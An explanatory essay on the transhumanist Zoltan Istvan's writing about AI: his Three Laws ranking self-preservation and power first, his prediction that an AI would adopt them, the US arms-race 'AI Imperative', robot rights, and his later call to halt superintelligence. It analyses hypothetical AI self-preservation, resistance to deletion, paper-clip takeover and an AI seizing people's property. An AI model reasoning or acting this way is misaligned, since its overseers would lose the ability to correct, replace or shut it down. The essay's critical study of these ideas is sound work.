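# Zoltan Istvan on artificial intelligence and its dangers

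## Who is Zoltan Istvan, and why did he expect an AI to put itself first?

Zoltan Istvan (born Zoltan Istvan Gyurko in Los Angeles in 1973) is an American writer and political candidate. He promotes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. The son of Hungarian immigrants, he studied philosophy and religion at Columbia University. At 21 he set off to sail around the world alone, and he later reported for the National Geographic Channel, sometimes from war zones. In 2013 he self-published a novel, *The Transhumanist Wager*, and the attention it drew gave him a second career as a commentator. In *Modern Journalism*, he says he wrote almost 300 opinion articles over the following decade. He wrote the most between 2014 and 2016, when he had columns at Vice, Psychology Today and HuffPost.

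Istvan founded the Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and ran as its candidate for US president in 2016, touring the country in a coffin-shaped bus. He wasn't on the ballot in any state and received 95 write-in votes. He ran for governor of California as a Libertarian in 2018, finishing fifteenth with 14,462 votes, and sought the Republican nomination for president in 2020, receiving 0.07 percent of the vote. He entered the 2026 race for governor as a Democrat with a programme on AI and robots, but withdrew before the primary. He has never come close to winning office, and any influence he has comes from publicity.

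Most of what Istvan has written about AI concerns machines far more general than those that existed when he started. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Many people expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because an AGI could do AI research and so help design its successor. The singularity usually means the point at which intelligence grows beyond human understanding, which machines could reach without people. Istvan's definition is narrower and requires a human mind to merge with technology, either through a brain implant or by being copied into a computer (uploading).

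### The novel and its wager

Istvan (2013), in *Death is Not Destiny*, recalls almost stepping on a landmine in Vietnam's demilitarised zone while filming a story on bomb diggers. He writes that moments like that convinced him that human life is worth preserving indefinitely, "at any cost". The hero of the novel, the philosopher Jethro Knights, has the same near miss and draws the same lesson. Knights campaigns for research into life extension while Christian terrorists kill transhumanists and an increasingly theocratic American government outlaws their work. He moves the research to Transhumania, a floating city-state of willing scientists, defeats the governments that attack it, and begins remaking civilisation on transhumanist lines. He argues mainly with Zoe Bach, the surgeon he loves, who shares much of his transhumanism but believes absolutely in an afterlife and regards death as part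 of life.

The philosophy behind the plot has the forbidding name of Teleological Egocentric Functionalism. Istvan, in *The Transhumanist Wager*, rests it on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A reasoning person who loves and values life will want to live as long as possible, which amounts to wanting immortality.
2. Nobody can know whether they will be immortal once they die.
3. Doing nothing does not improve the odds, since everyone seems bound to die someday and may then cease to exist.
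4. The most logical course is therefore to do something scientifically constructive about immortality before dying.

The name recalls Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a sensible gambler would live as a believer, because the stake is finite and the prize, heaven, is infinite. Istvan makes the same bet on science instead of religion.

Valuing life does not seem to imply wanting it never to end, just as someone can love a city without wishing to live there always. A defender of Istvan could reasonably reply that if you value life today you will want to see tomorrow, tomorrow you will want the day after, and no day will come on which you would choose to stop. But each of those wishes depends on life still being good that day. The argument therefore supports only a life with no fixed end that a person may leave, which is much less than immortality. That may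 be all Istvan needs, since in *Death is Not Destiny* he describes the choice as one between dying eventually and trying to live indefinitely, and the objection does not rule out the second. Zoe Bach is a harder case for him because she values life and accepts death, although he could answer that she expects immortality by another route.

The argument is weaker on the odds. Let Δ be the amount by which a person's effort raises their chance of an indefinitely long life, V the value to them of that life over an ordinary one, and C the value of what they give up to make that effort. Trying makes sense when Δ × V is greater than C. Istvan's premise is that doing nothing does not help, which doesn't establish how large Δ is for someone who tries. An idle person's odds aren't necessarily zero either, because they still benefit if other people's research succeeds.

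Pascal could ignore the size of Δ because his prize was infinite, and an infinite prize outweighs any finite sacrifice at any odds above zero. Istvan can't easily make the same argument. If the prize were infinite, prayer would be a good bet too, since by his own second premise nobody can rule out an afterlife. And medicine could deliver only a finite prize. A person who never aged but had a one-in-2,000 risk of dying in an accident each year would live about 2,000 years on average. Suppose that is the prize, and that a lifetime of campaigning and donating raises one's chance of winning it by one in ten thousand. The expected gain is about ten weeks, which would justify a modest donation but hardly a lifetime of devotion. If the increase were one in a hundred, the expected gain would be twenty years, and the case for devotion would look quite good.

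So the wager depends almost entirely on how close the science is. Istvan puts it "only decades away", and when he announced his first campaign in 2014 he spoke of overcoming ageing and death within 15 to 20 years, that is, between 2029 and 2034. He only asserts these dates. The wager is more persuasive as an argument about public spending than about private duty, because a research programme that slightly improves the odds improves them for everybody, and a whole country can share the cost.

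Even then, the four steps support only the conclusion that trying is worthwhile. They don't justify Istvan's much stronger claims that immortality is the most important and urgent goal for any human being, that opposition which directly interferes with a transhumanist's pursuit of it is "criminal manslaughter", and that transhumanists must protect their goals "via any means necessary".

### The Three Laws of Transhumanism

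Knights lives by three rules. The first is: "A transhumanist must safeguard one's own existence above all else." The second is to strive for omnipotence "as expediently as possible", so long as this does not conflict with the first. The third is to "safeguard value in the universe", so long as this conflicts with neither of the others. Istvan uses the word "omnipotender" for a person who seeks as much power as possible and acts on that aim.

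Istvan's laws take their form from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and may protect itself only when the other two laws allow. Istvan moves self-protection from the bottom to the top but keeps Asimov's strict ranking. A lower law matters only when the options are equal under the laws above it, so no amount of value in the universe can outweigh a loss under the First Law.

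A legislator might hold the deciding vote on a ban on anti-ageing research that would lower an elderly transhumanist's chance of survival. The legislator's life counts only as part of the value in the universe, which comes last. If killing the legislator would improve the transhumanist's prospects, after allowing for prison and retaliation, the laws permit it and, read literally, require it. The words about manslaughter and any means necessary make this reading plausible, though Istvan himself has pursued his aims through elections and newspaper columns.

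A strict ranking also causes a less obvious problem. Almost every action slightly changes one's chance of dying, so a person who really put survival above all else would never get to apply the other two laws. They would not sail alone around the world, and they would certainly not start a war. Knights follows the First Law much less faithfully than he thinks. The Second Law cannot work for two people at once, because two beings cannot both be omnipotent, and every omnipotender is a constant threat to every other.

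### The author and his hero

Other transhumanists were among the novel's sharper critics. Some shared its aim of extending life and admired the strength of its hero, Knights, but called the book overtly libertarian, anti-egalitarian and totalitarian. The plot supports the last charge. The BBC, in a notice that Istvan reprints on the novel's page, describes Knights as a revolutionary who takes over the world "to enforce a global authoritarian transhuman regime". Giulio Prisco, reviewing the book, had "mixed love/hate feelings" and saw in Knights a more radical version of John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. The interviewer in Singularity Weblog's *The Transhumanist Wager Is A Choice We’ll All Have To Make* enjoyed the book but found its story of a lone hero against an evil government simplistic. A review from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, said that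 Knights defines transhumanism in his own way, and that by using the movement's name he opens himself to scrutiny from its actual members.

Not everyone objected to the novel. In *The Businessman as Radical Revolutionary in Zoltan Istvan's "The Transhumanist Wager"*, Gennady Stolyarov read it as a portrait of how businesses united behind a philosophical goal can transform the world. He succeeded Istvan as chairman of the Transhumanist Party after the 2016 election. But Amon Twyman, then leader of the UK Transhumanist Party, publicly distanced his party from Istvan's campaign in October 2015.

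Istvan answers that Knights arguably does go too far in some ways, and that a main purpose of the book was to start a public discussion about life extension and transhumanism. A novelist can fairly defend the war and the world government this way, and the dictatorship is Knights's idea. But the wager and the Three Laws are Istvan's own views. He presents them on his website as a serious philosophy, and he went on to argue for the laws outside fiction. In 2013 he was careful to attribute to Knights the demand that people use every tool of science immediately, but in his own voice he called the hero's success "a victory for all of civilization".

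### From the laws to a machine

By the autumn of 2014 Istvan had extended the laws from people to AI. In *Relational Transhumanism*, a reply published on 2 October in the transhumanist magazine *H+*, Micah Redding (2014) describes them as a system of ethics that Istvan believes a transhumanist should follow and an artificial intelligence will embrace. Istvan is thus recommending the laws to people but predicting that an AI will adopt them, and that prediction needs some mechanism that would lead an AI to do so.

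The most likely route to an AI that puts itself first is that a superintelligence could examine and rewrite the rules its makers gave it. Human morality developed among creatures with bodies, families and a fear of punishment, so a mind with none of these would have no special reason to follow it. Such an AI would have to keep existing to do whatever it chose, which is the reason for the First Law. The Second Law follows because power helps with almost any project. The AI would have to secure its survival and power before pursuing anything else it cared about, as the Third Law provides.

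The step about existence is strong, but it starts from goals and owes little to intelligence, which here means skill at finding means to an end. A program that plans the best route across a city and then stops has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, and making it a thousand times better at planning routes would not give it one. An AI whose job is to keep a hospital supplied for ten years does have a reason to avoid being switched off, if it understands that this could happen and that the supplies would then stop. That reason comes from its job, though the AI needs intelligence to notice it.

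This reverses Istvan's order. The hospital AI puts the supplies first and values its own survival only as a means to them, so it should accept deletion if a better system were ready to take over. An AI obeying the First Law would refuse. In practice the two could behave similarly, because an AI with a vast goal and no trust in any successor would fight for its existence about as hard as one that simply wanted to live. The difference still matters to designers, who can try to choose goals that end at a certain date or that lose nothing when someone else takes over. Such choices would be useless if every sufficiently clever machine arrived at selfishness by reasoning alone.

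Researchers writing about the problem at the time tended to give design a larger role than Istvan did. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave a talk in July 2013 on the "basic rational drives" that underlie intelligent systems, which sounds close to Istvan's view, but he also held that these systems could have hugely positive or unexpectedly negative effects depending on how people design them. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the use of superhuman intelligence for good as something its creators have to ensure, which implies that an AI is neither kind nor selfish by default. An AI might also learn a wish to survive from its training data, since nearly everyone who ever wrote anything wanted to go on living. Further training might weaken a habit learned this way.

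Redding objects that the laws make selfishness the ultimate value, when all life exists in a web of interactions and cutting oneself off from it leads to disaster. He argues that others are necessary for thriving as well as survival, because new and resilient ideas come from combining unlike things, as with Lennon and McCartney. He makes the same point about sexual reproduction, and concludes from 3.6 billion years of life that diversity works better than uniformity.

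Redding's argument is a good one against the laws as advice to human beings, though it doesn't refute the First Law. A selfish person who accepted all of it would cooperate out of self-interest. Redding undermines the picture of the lone omnipotender who needs nobody. His argument is weaker against the prediction about AI. People depend on one another because none of us can grow our own food and also set our own broken leg, but a superintelligence that could run power stations and build its own chips might have no such need. Redding anticipates this objection and replies that life has never worked that way. But his evidence comes from evolved organisms, and even among those, bacteria have done very well without sex. An AI that took his advice about diversity could make many varied copies of itself, so he gives it a reason to want company, but not necessarily human company.

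Istvan has not always treated an AI's selfishness as certain. Foresight for Development's *Artificial Intelligence* reports an online session at which a viewer asked him whether Asimov's laws would be enough to program human ethics into AI. He suggested that a utilitarian code would be more appropriate. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally, so this is close to the opposite of Istvan's own First Law. The two positions are consistent if his laws describe what an AI would do when left to itself and the utilitarian code is what programmers should install. But the code would then work only if the AI kept it after examining it, and Istvan's 2014 prediction depends on AIs discarding such codes.

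By 2025, Istvan was calling for a halt to superintelligence, and one of his worries did not depend on any theory of machine morality. *Zoltan Istvan on Technology*, part of OnTheIssues' collection of candidates' statements, includes a passage dated 28 January 2025 and credited to Newsweek. In it he warns that rules will not stop programmers from letting autonomous AIs loose "into the wild", just as laws have not rid the web of crime. Some might do it for kicks, others for profit, and some as terrorism against the world economy. The comparison with the web works well for copying an existing model, but less well for building a new one at the frontier, because that takes data centres that a government can find. Still, not every designer will want a harmless machine, so it is less reassuring to say that everything depends on design.

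In an investment newsletter two days after that date, Brian Maher (2025) quoted Istvan on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who taught Istvan at Oxford. Someone tells a powerful AI to turn everything into paper clips, and nobody can stop it from consuming buildings, animals and perhaps people. Such an AI is as dangerous as any that Istvan had imagined in 2014, but it does not follow the Three Laws. It would guard its own existence for the sake of making paper clips, and once it had used up everything else, it would have a good reason to turn itself into paper clips too.

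## Why did he want America to build superintelligence first, and people to merge with it?

In March 2015, while running for president, Istvan published *A Global Arms Race to Create a Superintelligent AI is Looming* on Motherboard, Vice's technology site. He wrote that he wanted AI "to belong exclusively to America", though he hoped the country would share the non-military benefits with the world. He asked readers to imagine that North Korea, Iran or Russia built a superintelligence first and told it to break American codes, hack into the computers tied to nuclear warheads, and seize control of power grids and water treatment plants everywhere outside its own borders.

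### The AI Imperative

Istvan gives the name "AI Imperative" to three premises:

1. Superintelligence is probably possible and, with enough resources, could arrive within a short time, such as 10 to 20 years.
2. Assuming that people can control it, whoever launches one first will probably have the strongest one indefinitely, because they can program it to undermine all other AIs or stop them from being developed.
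3. Whichever government first launches and controls a superintelligence will almost certainly run the most powerful nation in the world.

He then considers four courses of action. The first is a worldwide ban that treats AI like chemical weapons. He doubts that people and companies would give up such large benefits, and he thinks stopping a technology has never really worked because someone carries on, openly or in secret. The second is for an international consortium to build the AI. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons shows why this is unlikely, since countries cooperate much more readily on a space station than on military power. The third is for a democratic world government to build it. He likes that idea and suspects it is inevitable in the long run, but it would take longer than 10 to 20 years. The remaining option is for America to build it first, which he calls "the one America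 is going to pick" whichever party is in office.

He dismisses the alternatives rather quickly. Countries have in fact destroyed their declared stocks of chemical weapons, the last of them in 2023, although those weapons were easy to give up because they never gave anyone dominance. The space station is also an odd example because, as Forward Thinking's *The AI Arms Race Part Two* (2016) points out, the space programme began as a branch of the Cold War. Rivals can evidently move from competition to cooperation, but it took four decades to get from Sputnik to the space station, and Istvan thought the world had two at most.

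Istvan calls the Imperative "tautological in nature". A tautology is true whatever the facts are, but each of these premises is a factual claim that could be false. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which begins by assuming that the AI can be controlled. Only months earlier, he had predicted that an AI would put its own existence above everything else, and America would not keep control of an AI like that for long.

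The worry doesn't depend on his theory of machine selfishness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that training rewards an AI for what it does and reveals little about why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. Istvan seems to have become less confident about controlling AI during the campaign. In Motherboard's *We Must Destroy Nukes Before an Artificial Intelligence Learns to Use Them*, he raised the possibility of a "Terminator scenario" and wanted all nuclear weapons dismantled, though he still expected the first country with a superintelligence to be able to rewrite everyone's nuclear codes.

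The main complaint on LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed the dangers of superintelligence for years, was also about control. One commenter compared Istvan to someone who pictures the internet as a very fast postal system. Another argued that an AI with the wrong goals would be equally catastrophic no matter who built it, and a third joked that an American one would, for sentimental reasons, turn Americans into paper clips last. Some commenters defended Istvan. One thought a superintelligence could have an owner in theory, if some channel of control stayed open. Another suggested a charitable reading, that he hoped the first superintelligence would have American rather than Chinese values.

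The post that began the discussion, *Transhumanist Nationalism and AI Politics*, made a different point by replacing America with China in Istvan's passage, so that a Chinese patriot fears an AI launched by the American National Security Agency, Israel or India. This does little to weaken his prediction, since he expected every powerful nation to think this way. It is a bigger problem for his preference for an American monopoly, because a patriot elsewhere could adapt every reason he gives for it.

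Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence might not keep its owner ahead "indefinitely". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that dominance may depend on the size of the lead. If AI improves in levels, a country whose AI is at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is also hard to keep when rivals can steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced states.

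Istvan's best reply would be that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs, could turn a few months' lead into a huge one. That may be right, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast development also makes people more likely to lose control of the AIs, in which case no country would dominate.

The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what good it is to reach AGI a year or two before China and then stand by while China catches up. Istvan's answer is that the winner should have its AI sabotage every other one. But this means attacking the most important projects of nuclear-armed states, and a state that saw the attack coming would have a reason to strike first. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that governments would start such a war today, partly because governments tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think war would become much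 more likely if one side's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might persuade America to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Acting on the Imperative becomes more dangerous for America if other governments come to believe it.

### From a prediction to advice

In the March essay, Istvan uses the Imperative to explain why an arms race is likely. In a follow-up the same year, *What if One Country Achieves the Singularity First?*, he restates it as the view that "nations should do all they can to develop artificial intelligence". That is a recommendation, and it doesn't follow from the prediction that nations are likely to race.

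Whether the advice is any good depends heavily on the risk of losing control. Here is an illustration, with invented numbers that are not Istvan's. Two nations each choose to build a superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 10, a rival's win is worth −10, and holding back together is worth 0. Loss of control costs both of them 100. If both build, each is equally likely to be first, and the risk of losing control is the same whether one builds or both do. The average results for one nation are then:

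| Its choice | Rival's choice | No risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Hold back | 10 | 4.5 | −12 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Build | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| Hold back | Build | −10 | −14.5 | −28 |

If building superintelligence carries no risk, each nation does better by building it whatever its rival does, so Istvan's advice is sound for each. At a 5% risk, building is still better for each nation, but the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both end up at −5 when they could have had 0 if neither built.

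If *p* is the risk of catastrophe, building while a rival holds back is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 1 in 11, about 9%. Above that level, a mutual halt is stable because neither nation gains by breaking it. A mutual race is also stable, because a nation that expects its rival to build faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and would prefer an even chance of winning to certain defeat.

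So above 9% the decision depends on whether a nation trusts its rival. In this example, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than (1 − *p*)/10*p*. It would need to be 90% confident at a risk of 10%, but only 40% confident at a risk of 20%. A greater danger therefore makes a halt easier to agree on, if both governments recognise the danger.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build a fuller model in which one country may be ahead and neither is sure who can succeed. They find four situations. In "Preemption", both countries race, as they do below 9% in the illustration. In "Trust", they can settle on either a race or a pause, as they can above 9%. In "Subversion", the leader pauses out of caution while the country behind races, hoping to overtake.

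In "Safe Harmony", the most hopeful case Roussel and colleagues describe, each country prefers to pause whatever the other does. The same preference can arise in the illustration if racing adds to the danger. Suppose that a nation building alone has a 10% chance of losing control, and that haste and secrecy raise this to more than 19% when two nations compete. Holding back is then better even if the rival builds. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Nobody knows the true risk, but it would not have to be very high to make Istvan's advice bad for the country that followed it.

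There is a better argument for being first, which Istvan doesn't make in either essay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for an American lead Rendall and colleagues discuss, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could give up part of its lead to work on safety. If America were likely to build a superintelligence more carefully than China, an American victory could lower the risk for everybody. But America would need a comfortable lead and a government willing to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little concern for the problem in the Trump administration, and in Roussel's model the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two countries are nearly level and a race would be fiercest.

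Urging a country to build superintelligence first can also help create a race to build it. The Foundational Research Institute (2013) had warned that an AI arms race could increase risk-taking and errors of judgement, and suggested that people might not want to publicise the idea too openly in case they sped up the race. Istvan, who wanted publicity for almost everything he wrote, presented the idea to a mass audience.

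### Merging and the Singularity Disparity

In the follow-up essay, Istvan considers what happens if one nation builds superintelligence first. His kind of singularity requires both a superintelligence and a way for people to merge with it. He thought the technology for merging was already on its way, citing hundreds of thousands of people with brain implants and an experiment the year before that passed thoughts between researchers in different countries.

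Ray Kurzweil, the futurist at Google, expected that people might upload their whole consciousness within 25 years. Istvan thought it could happen in 15 to 20, or between 2030 and 2035. Istvan's evidence is thin, because sending a simple signal between two brains is a very long way from copying one. According to The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, even Kurzweil's less ambitious plan to link brains to computers relies on a non-invasive way of installing implants that nobody has invented yet.

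A nation that owned both the superintelligence and the means of merging with it could decide who entered the singularity. Istvan imagines America admitting only Americans, or a government admitting only the very rich or senior party officials. This reminds him of religions that let only certain people into heaven, which he says was the biggest reason he became an atheist at 18. From this he derives the Singularity Disparity, which holds that, to guarantee its own existence, the first person or group to reach the singularity will do whatever is necessary to limit the power others can gain from it. He identifies this way of thinking with the omnipotender of his novel.

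He then suggests, more cheerfully, that the merged minds might lose interest in Earth within days and spread out as organised energy, leaving other nations free to follow. The two ideas fit together badly, because minds that wanted to exist indefinitely would have good reason to fear a second singularity, which might be the only thing able to threaten them. Indifferent minds could also harm the people left behind. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill even though its builders don't hate ants.

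Istvan ends the essay by admitting that there is "no easy answer" to how people on Earth could protect themselves from a merged group that wanted to enslave or destroy them. He frowns on the singularity for this reason, as he does on an omnipotent God, and dislikes any "single entity or group having that much possible power over another". This good objection applies equally to the American monopoly he had asked for in March.

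If the Disparity is true, merging protects those who merge first. Everyone else would need their permission to follow, and Istvan expects them to refuse it. He did not always present merging as protection. In Vice's *Why I Advocate for Becoming a Machine*, written during the presidential campaign, he recommends it as self-improvement. He writes that human eyes see only about 1 percent of the light spectrum, that biology is "frail" and "terminal", and that a transhumanist might like to throw a football more than a mile. These are good reasons to want a new body, but the improvements would not help against a hostile superintelligence.

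Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who also thought implants could let people keep pace with machines. But an implant speeds up the connection between a brain and a computer, not the brain itself. As the computer improved, the person would contribute less and less, and it would be hard to say in what sense they were keeping up. An uploaded mind could run faster, but the person it was copied from would be no safer than before.

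In a 2024 essay for Newsweek, Istvan wrote that it would make most sense to limit AI until people can merge with it "as something like equals", but that the danger of China or Russia developing superintelligence first rules this out. The race he had recommended in 2015 was now preventing the merger he wanted. Even on his earlier dates, superintelligence could easily arrive before anyone was ready to merge with it, since he expected it between 2025 and 2035 and uploading no sooner than 2030.

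He also predicts in the Newsweek essay that most people without an urgent medical need will refuse implants, for fear that an AI could read or control their minds. A defence that most people refuse can't protect people in general, so he proposes others:

- Shields around the brain, with constantly changing encryption, might keep out an AI's signals. They would do nothing against an AI that persuaded people in ordinary words or cut off their food.
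- Trillions of uploaded minds might be too numerous for an AI to destroy, like insects. But they would all live on computers, which is where an AI would be strongest.
- Millions of linked human minds might together match an AI's intelligence. Istvan concedes that the AI might corrupt the link.

He doesn't claim that any of these would work.

### How the 2015 forecasts have fared

Istvan's timetable of 2025 to 2035 looks much more plausible now than it did a few years ago. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined forecast was an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, well after his range ends.

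In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that 2027 will bring AI that a company would rather rely on than on the best human researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. These are forecasts, and beating experts at their work falls somewhat short of superintelligence as Istvan imagined it, but they make 2035 look like more than a wild guess.

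He was wrong about who would build superintelligence. He opened the March essay by telling readers to forget about a company or university creating it, and he expected the American military to spend trillions of dollars on AI over the next ten years. The Pentagon's total budget for that decade was roughly $7 trillion. The leading developers today are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still found relatively little government investment in the most advanced systems. The Forward Thinking hosts had anticipated this in 2016, arguing that companies were nimbler than government agencies and had stronger incentives to invest.

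His predictions about the politics were better. In 2015 he predicted that talk about AI would soon take on "nationalistic fervor", and compared the coming effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

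The evidence for the second race is more mixed than the speeches suggest. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that America has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of China's Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

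Companies are ahead in AI, which also weakens the Imperative, because it assumes a government will launch the first superintelligence and keep it to itself. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI better than any human researcher, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model too.

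## Why did he come to want superintelligence stopped?

Istvan (2018) introduced an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, with a summary that gave humanity "only one viable option" for surviving alongside more capable machines. People had to merge with their creations and "go full cyborg", or machines might easily replace them. His view changed in stages over the next seven years, and by 2025 he wanted governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

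### Rights in exchange for mercy

In *Why Giving Rights to Robots Might One Day Save Humans*, a Newsweek essay that had appeared by June 2024, Istvan considers how people might deal with a machine thousands of times more powerful than they are. He thinks they are unlikely to stop work on AGI, just as they didn't stop building nuclear weapons, because governments and businesses want power and growth too much. He considers it risky to leave the machine alone, since it might take offence at the damage people do to the planet. Uploading human minds into an early AI might help people guide it towards kindness, but he sees "no guarantee" of success and worries that the AI might feel violated. He therefore proposes giving robots rights, kindness and support once their intelligence begins to rival ours, in the hope that a later superintelligence will be grateful.

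Istvan already supported rights for machines on civil-rights grounds, based on what a thinking being deserves. In *Becoming Transhuman* (Cato Unbound, 2018), he recalls taking a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol during his first presidential campaign. It covered "sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs, and other advanced sapient life forms". The later argument is instead a wager like Pascal's, with God replaced by a superintelligence that might either give its makers eternal happiness or wipe them out. Istvan also cites Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people for not having helped to create it.

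An old objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and pleasing one may offend another. A superintelligence might be grateful for the rights people gave earlier robots, but it might also see those robots as rivals or resent having been made. Treating robots kindly still seems a better guess than treating them cruelly, but the guess is too uncertain for humanity to rely on it much for its security.

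Wesley J. Smith, who chairs the Center on Human Exceptionalism at the Discovery Institute, finds the proposal absurd. In *Robots Should Not Have “Rights”*, Smith (2025) objects to comparing robots with women and with the victims of racial injustice. He argues that denying those people rights was wrong because it treated inherent equals as unequal. This only partly answers the civil-rights argument, because people who make that argument think some future machines might be our equals, and Smith needs a reason why no machine could be. It also doesn't address the wager, because someone who agreed that robots deserve nothing could still think it prudent to be nice to them. Istvan mentions the comparison with women's suffrage only to set it aside.

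A bigger problem with the wager is that a superintelligence might have no reason to return the favour. People often return favours because they expect to meet again. Suppose an AI gains 6 units of value a year by trading peacefully with people. If it seized everything they own, it would gain 10 in the first year but only 2 in each later year, because it still needs things that only willing people can supply. Compared with trading, it would gain an extra 4 in the first year, then lose 4 every year afterwards. If it values each year at least half as much as the year before, it will keep the peace. But as it learns to manage without people, the yearly gain after a seizure rises from 2. Once that gain reaches 6, the AI loses nothing by seizing everything, however patient it is.

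Rights could therefore do some good while machines rival human intelligence but still depend on people, because a robot that owned property and could enforce a contract would have something to lose in a conflict. Istvan proposes granting rights at about this time, but he wants them to protect people from the godlike machine that comes later, which would no longer have this incentive to avoid conflict.

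Gratitude can outlast dependence, as when grown children look after parents who can no longer do anything for them. But people got that feeling from evolution and upbringing, and an AI would have it only if its training happened to produce it. Designers who knew how to make an AI's gratitude last could presumably make it care about people directly, and then nobody would need to earn its mercy. Istvan's own 2014 theory is even less encouraging, because an AI that put its existence and power above everything else would accept the rights and feel that it owed nothing.

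A selfish superintelligence might still have one reason to be merciful. If it expected to meet something stronger, such as its own successor or an AI from another planet, it might want the strong to spare the weak as a general rule. But its mercy would help it only if the stronger being learned how it had treated people and cared about that.

Istvan treats the wager as having almost no downside, but that is true only of decent treatment, not of legal rights. A government that gives robots a right to keep running can't switch off one that misbehaves, and robots allowed to own property and copy themselves could soon outnumber and outspend their makers. Granting such rights before people knew how to control the robots would increase the danger the rights were supposed to guard against.

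### Marks and the machine that cannot create

Smith also hosted a debate between Istvan and Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University and Smith's colleague at the Discovery Institute. In *Robert J. Marks II and Zoltan Istvan on the Promise — or Threat*, Smith introduces Marks as "an AI enthusiast". But Marks thinks AI can never be creative, be conscious or understand what it does. According to the summary in Mind Matters' *Robert Marks & Zoltan Istvan Debate AI and Transhumanism*, he thinks the danger comes from unintended consequences and malicious people. Istvan replied that AI could pass beyond human understanding and control, and might threaten humanity's existence.

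Creativity matters to this dispute because a machine that could only rearrange what people had given it would have trouble devising a plan that its keepers hadn't foreseen. Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can do more than that, because a proof is either valid or not, and nobody can have copied a proof that did not exist before. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method, which dated from 1969. By late 2026 AI had settled famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which everyone would call creative if a person had done it.

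Marks has favoured a stricter standard, the Lovelace test, under which a program is creative only if its programmers cannot explain how it produced its result. If the test demands an explanation of the particular result, today's models often pass, since their makers can't trace most of what happens inside them. Marks could reply that engineers understand these systems in outline, because they designed the training and the search. But a neuroscientist can explain a mathematician's brain in outline too, and that doesn't make the mathematician any less creative.

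Creativity includes deciding which questions are worth asking, as mathematicians do, and AI has shown less of this than of solving problems that other people have posed. But an AI would need only the ability to solve problems to get around a safeguard, because a safeguard is a problem that someone else has posed.

The mathematics doesn't show whether AI is conscious, and Marks may be right that AI never will be. But it could be dangerous without being conscious, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without enjoying the game. Marks and Istvan also agree more about the danger than they appear to. The paper-clip AI is a case of unintended consequences, since it makes the paper clips its owner asked for. The two men disagree mainly about how capable such an AI could become, and on this the evidence has shifted strongly in Istvan's favour.

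### When AGI overtook the life sciences

In a 2024 interview with the news site Decrypt, Istvan said that AI had overtaken the life sciences. He now expected AGI to arrive before indefinite lifespans, and he thought it might be the greatest threat to them. He had spent a decade campaigning against death, and until then he could see faster progress in any technology as helpful to that cause.

The Transhumanist Wager tells people to do whatever gives them the best chance of living indefinitely. Let *b* be the chance that medicine defeats ageing in time for a person if nobody builds a superintelligence. Let *q* be the chance that a superintelligence kills that person, and *a* the chance that it defeats ageing in time if it doesn't kill them. By the Wager's logic, the person should want superintelligence stopped when *b* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *a*.

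An optimist about medicine can easily meet that condition, because he expects that ordinary science will probably reach the same goal without the risk of building a dangerous machine. If *b* is 60 percent and *a* is 90 percent, he should oppose superintelligence once the risk of death passes one in three.

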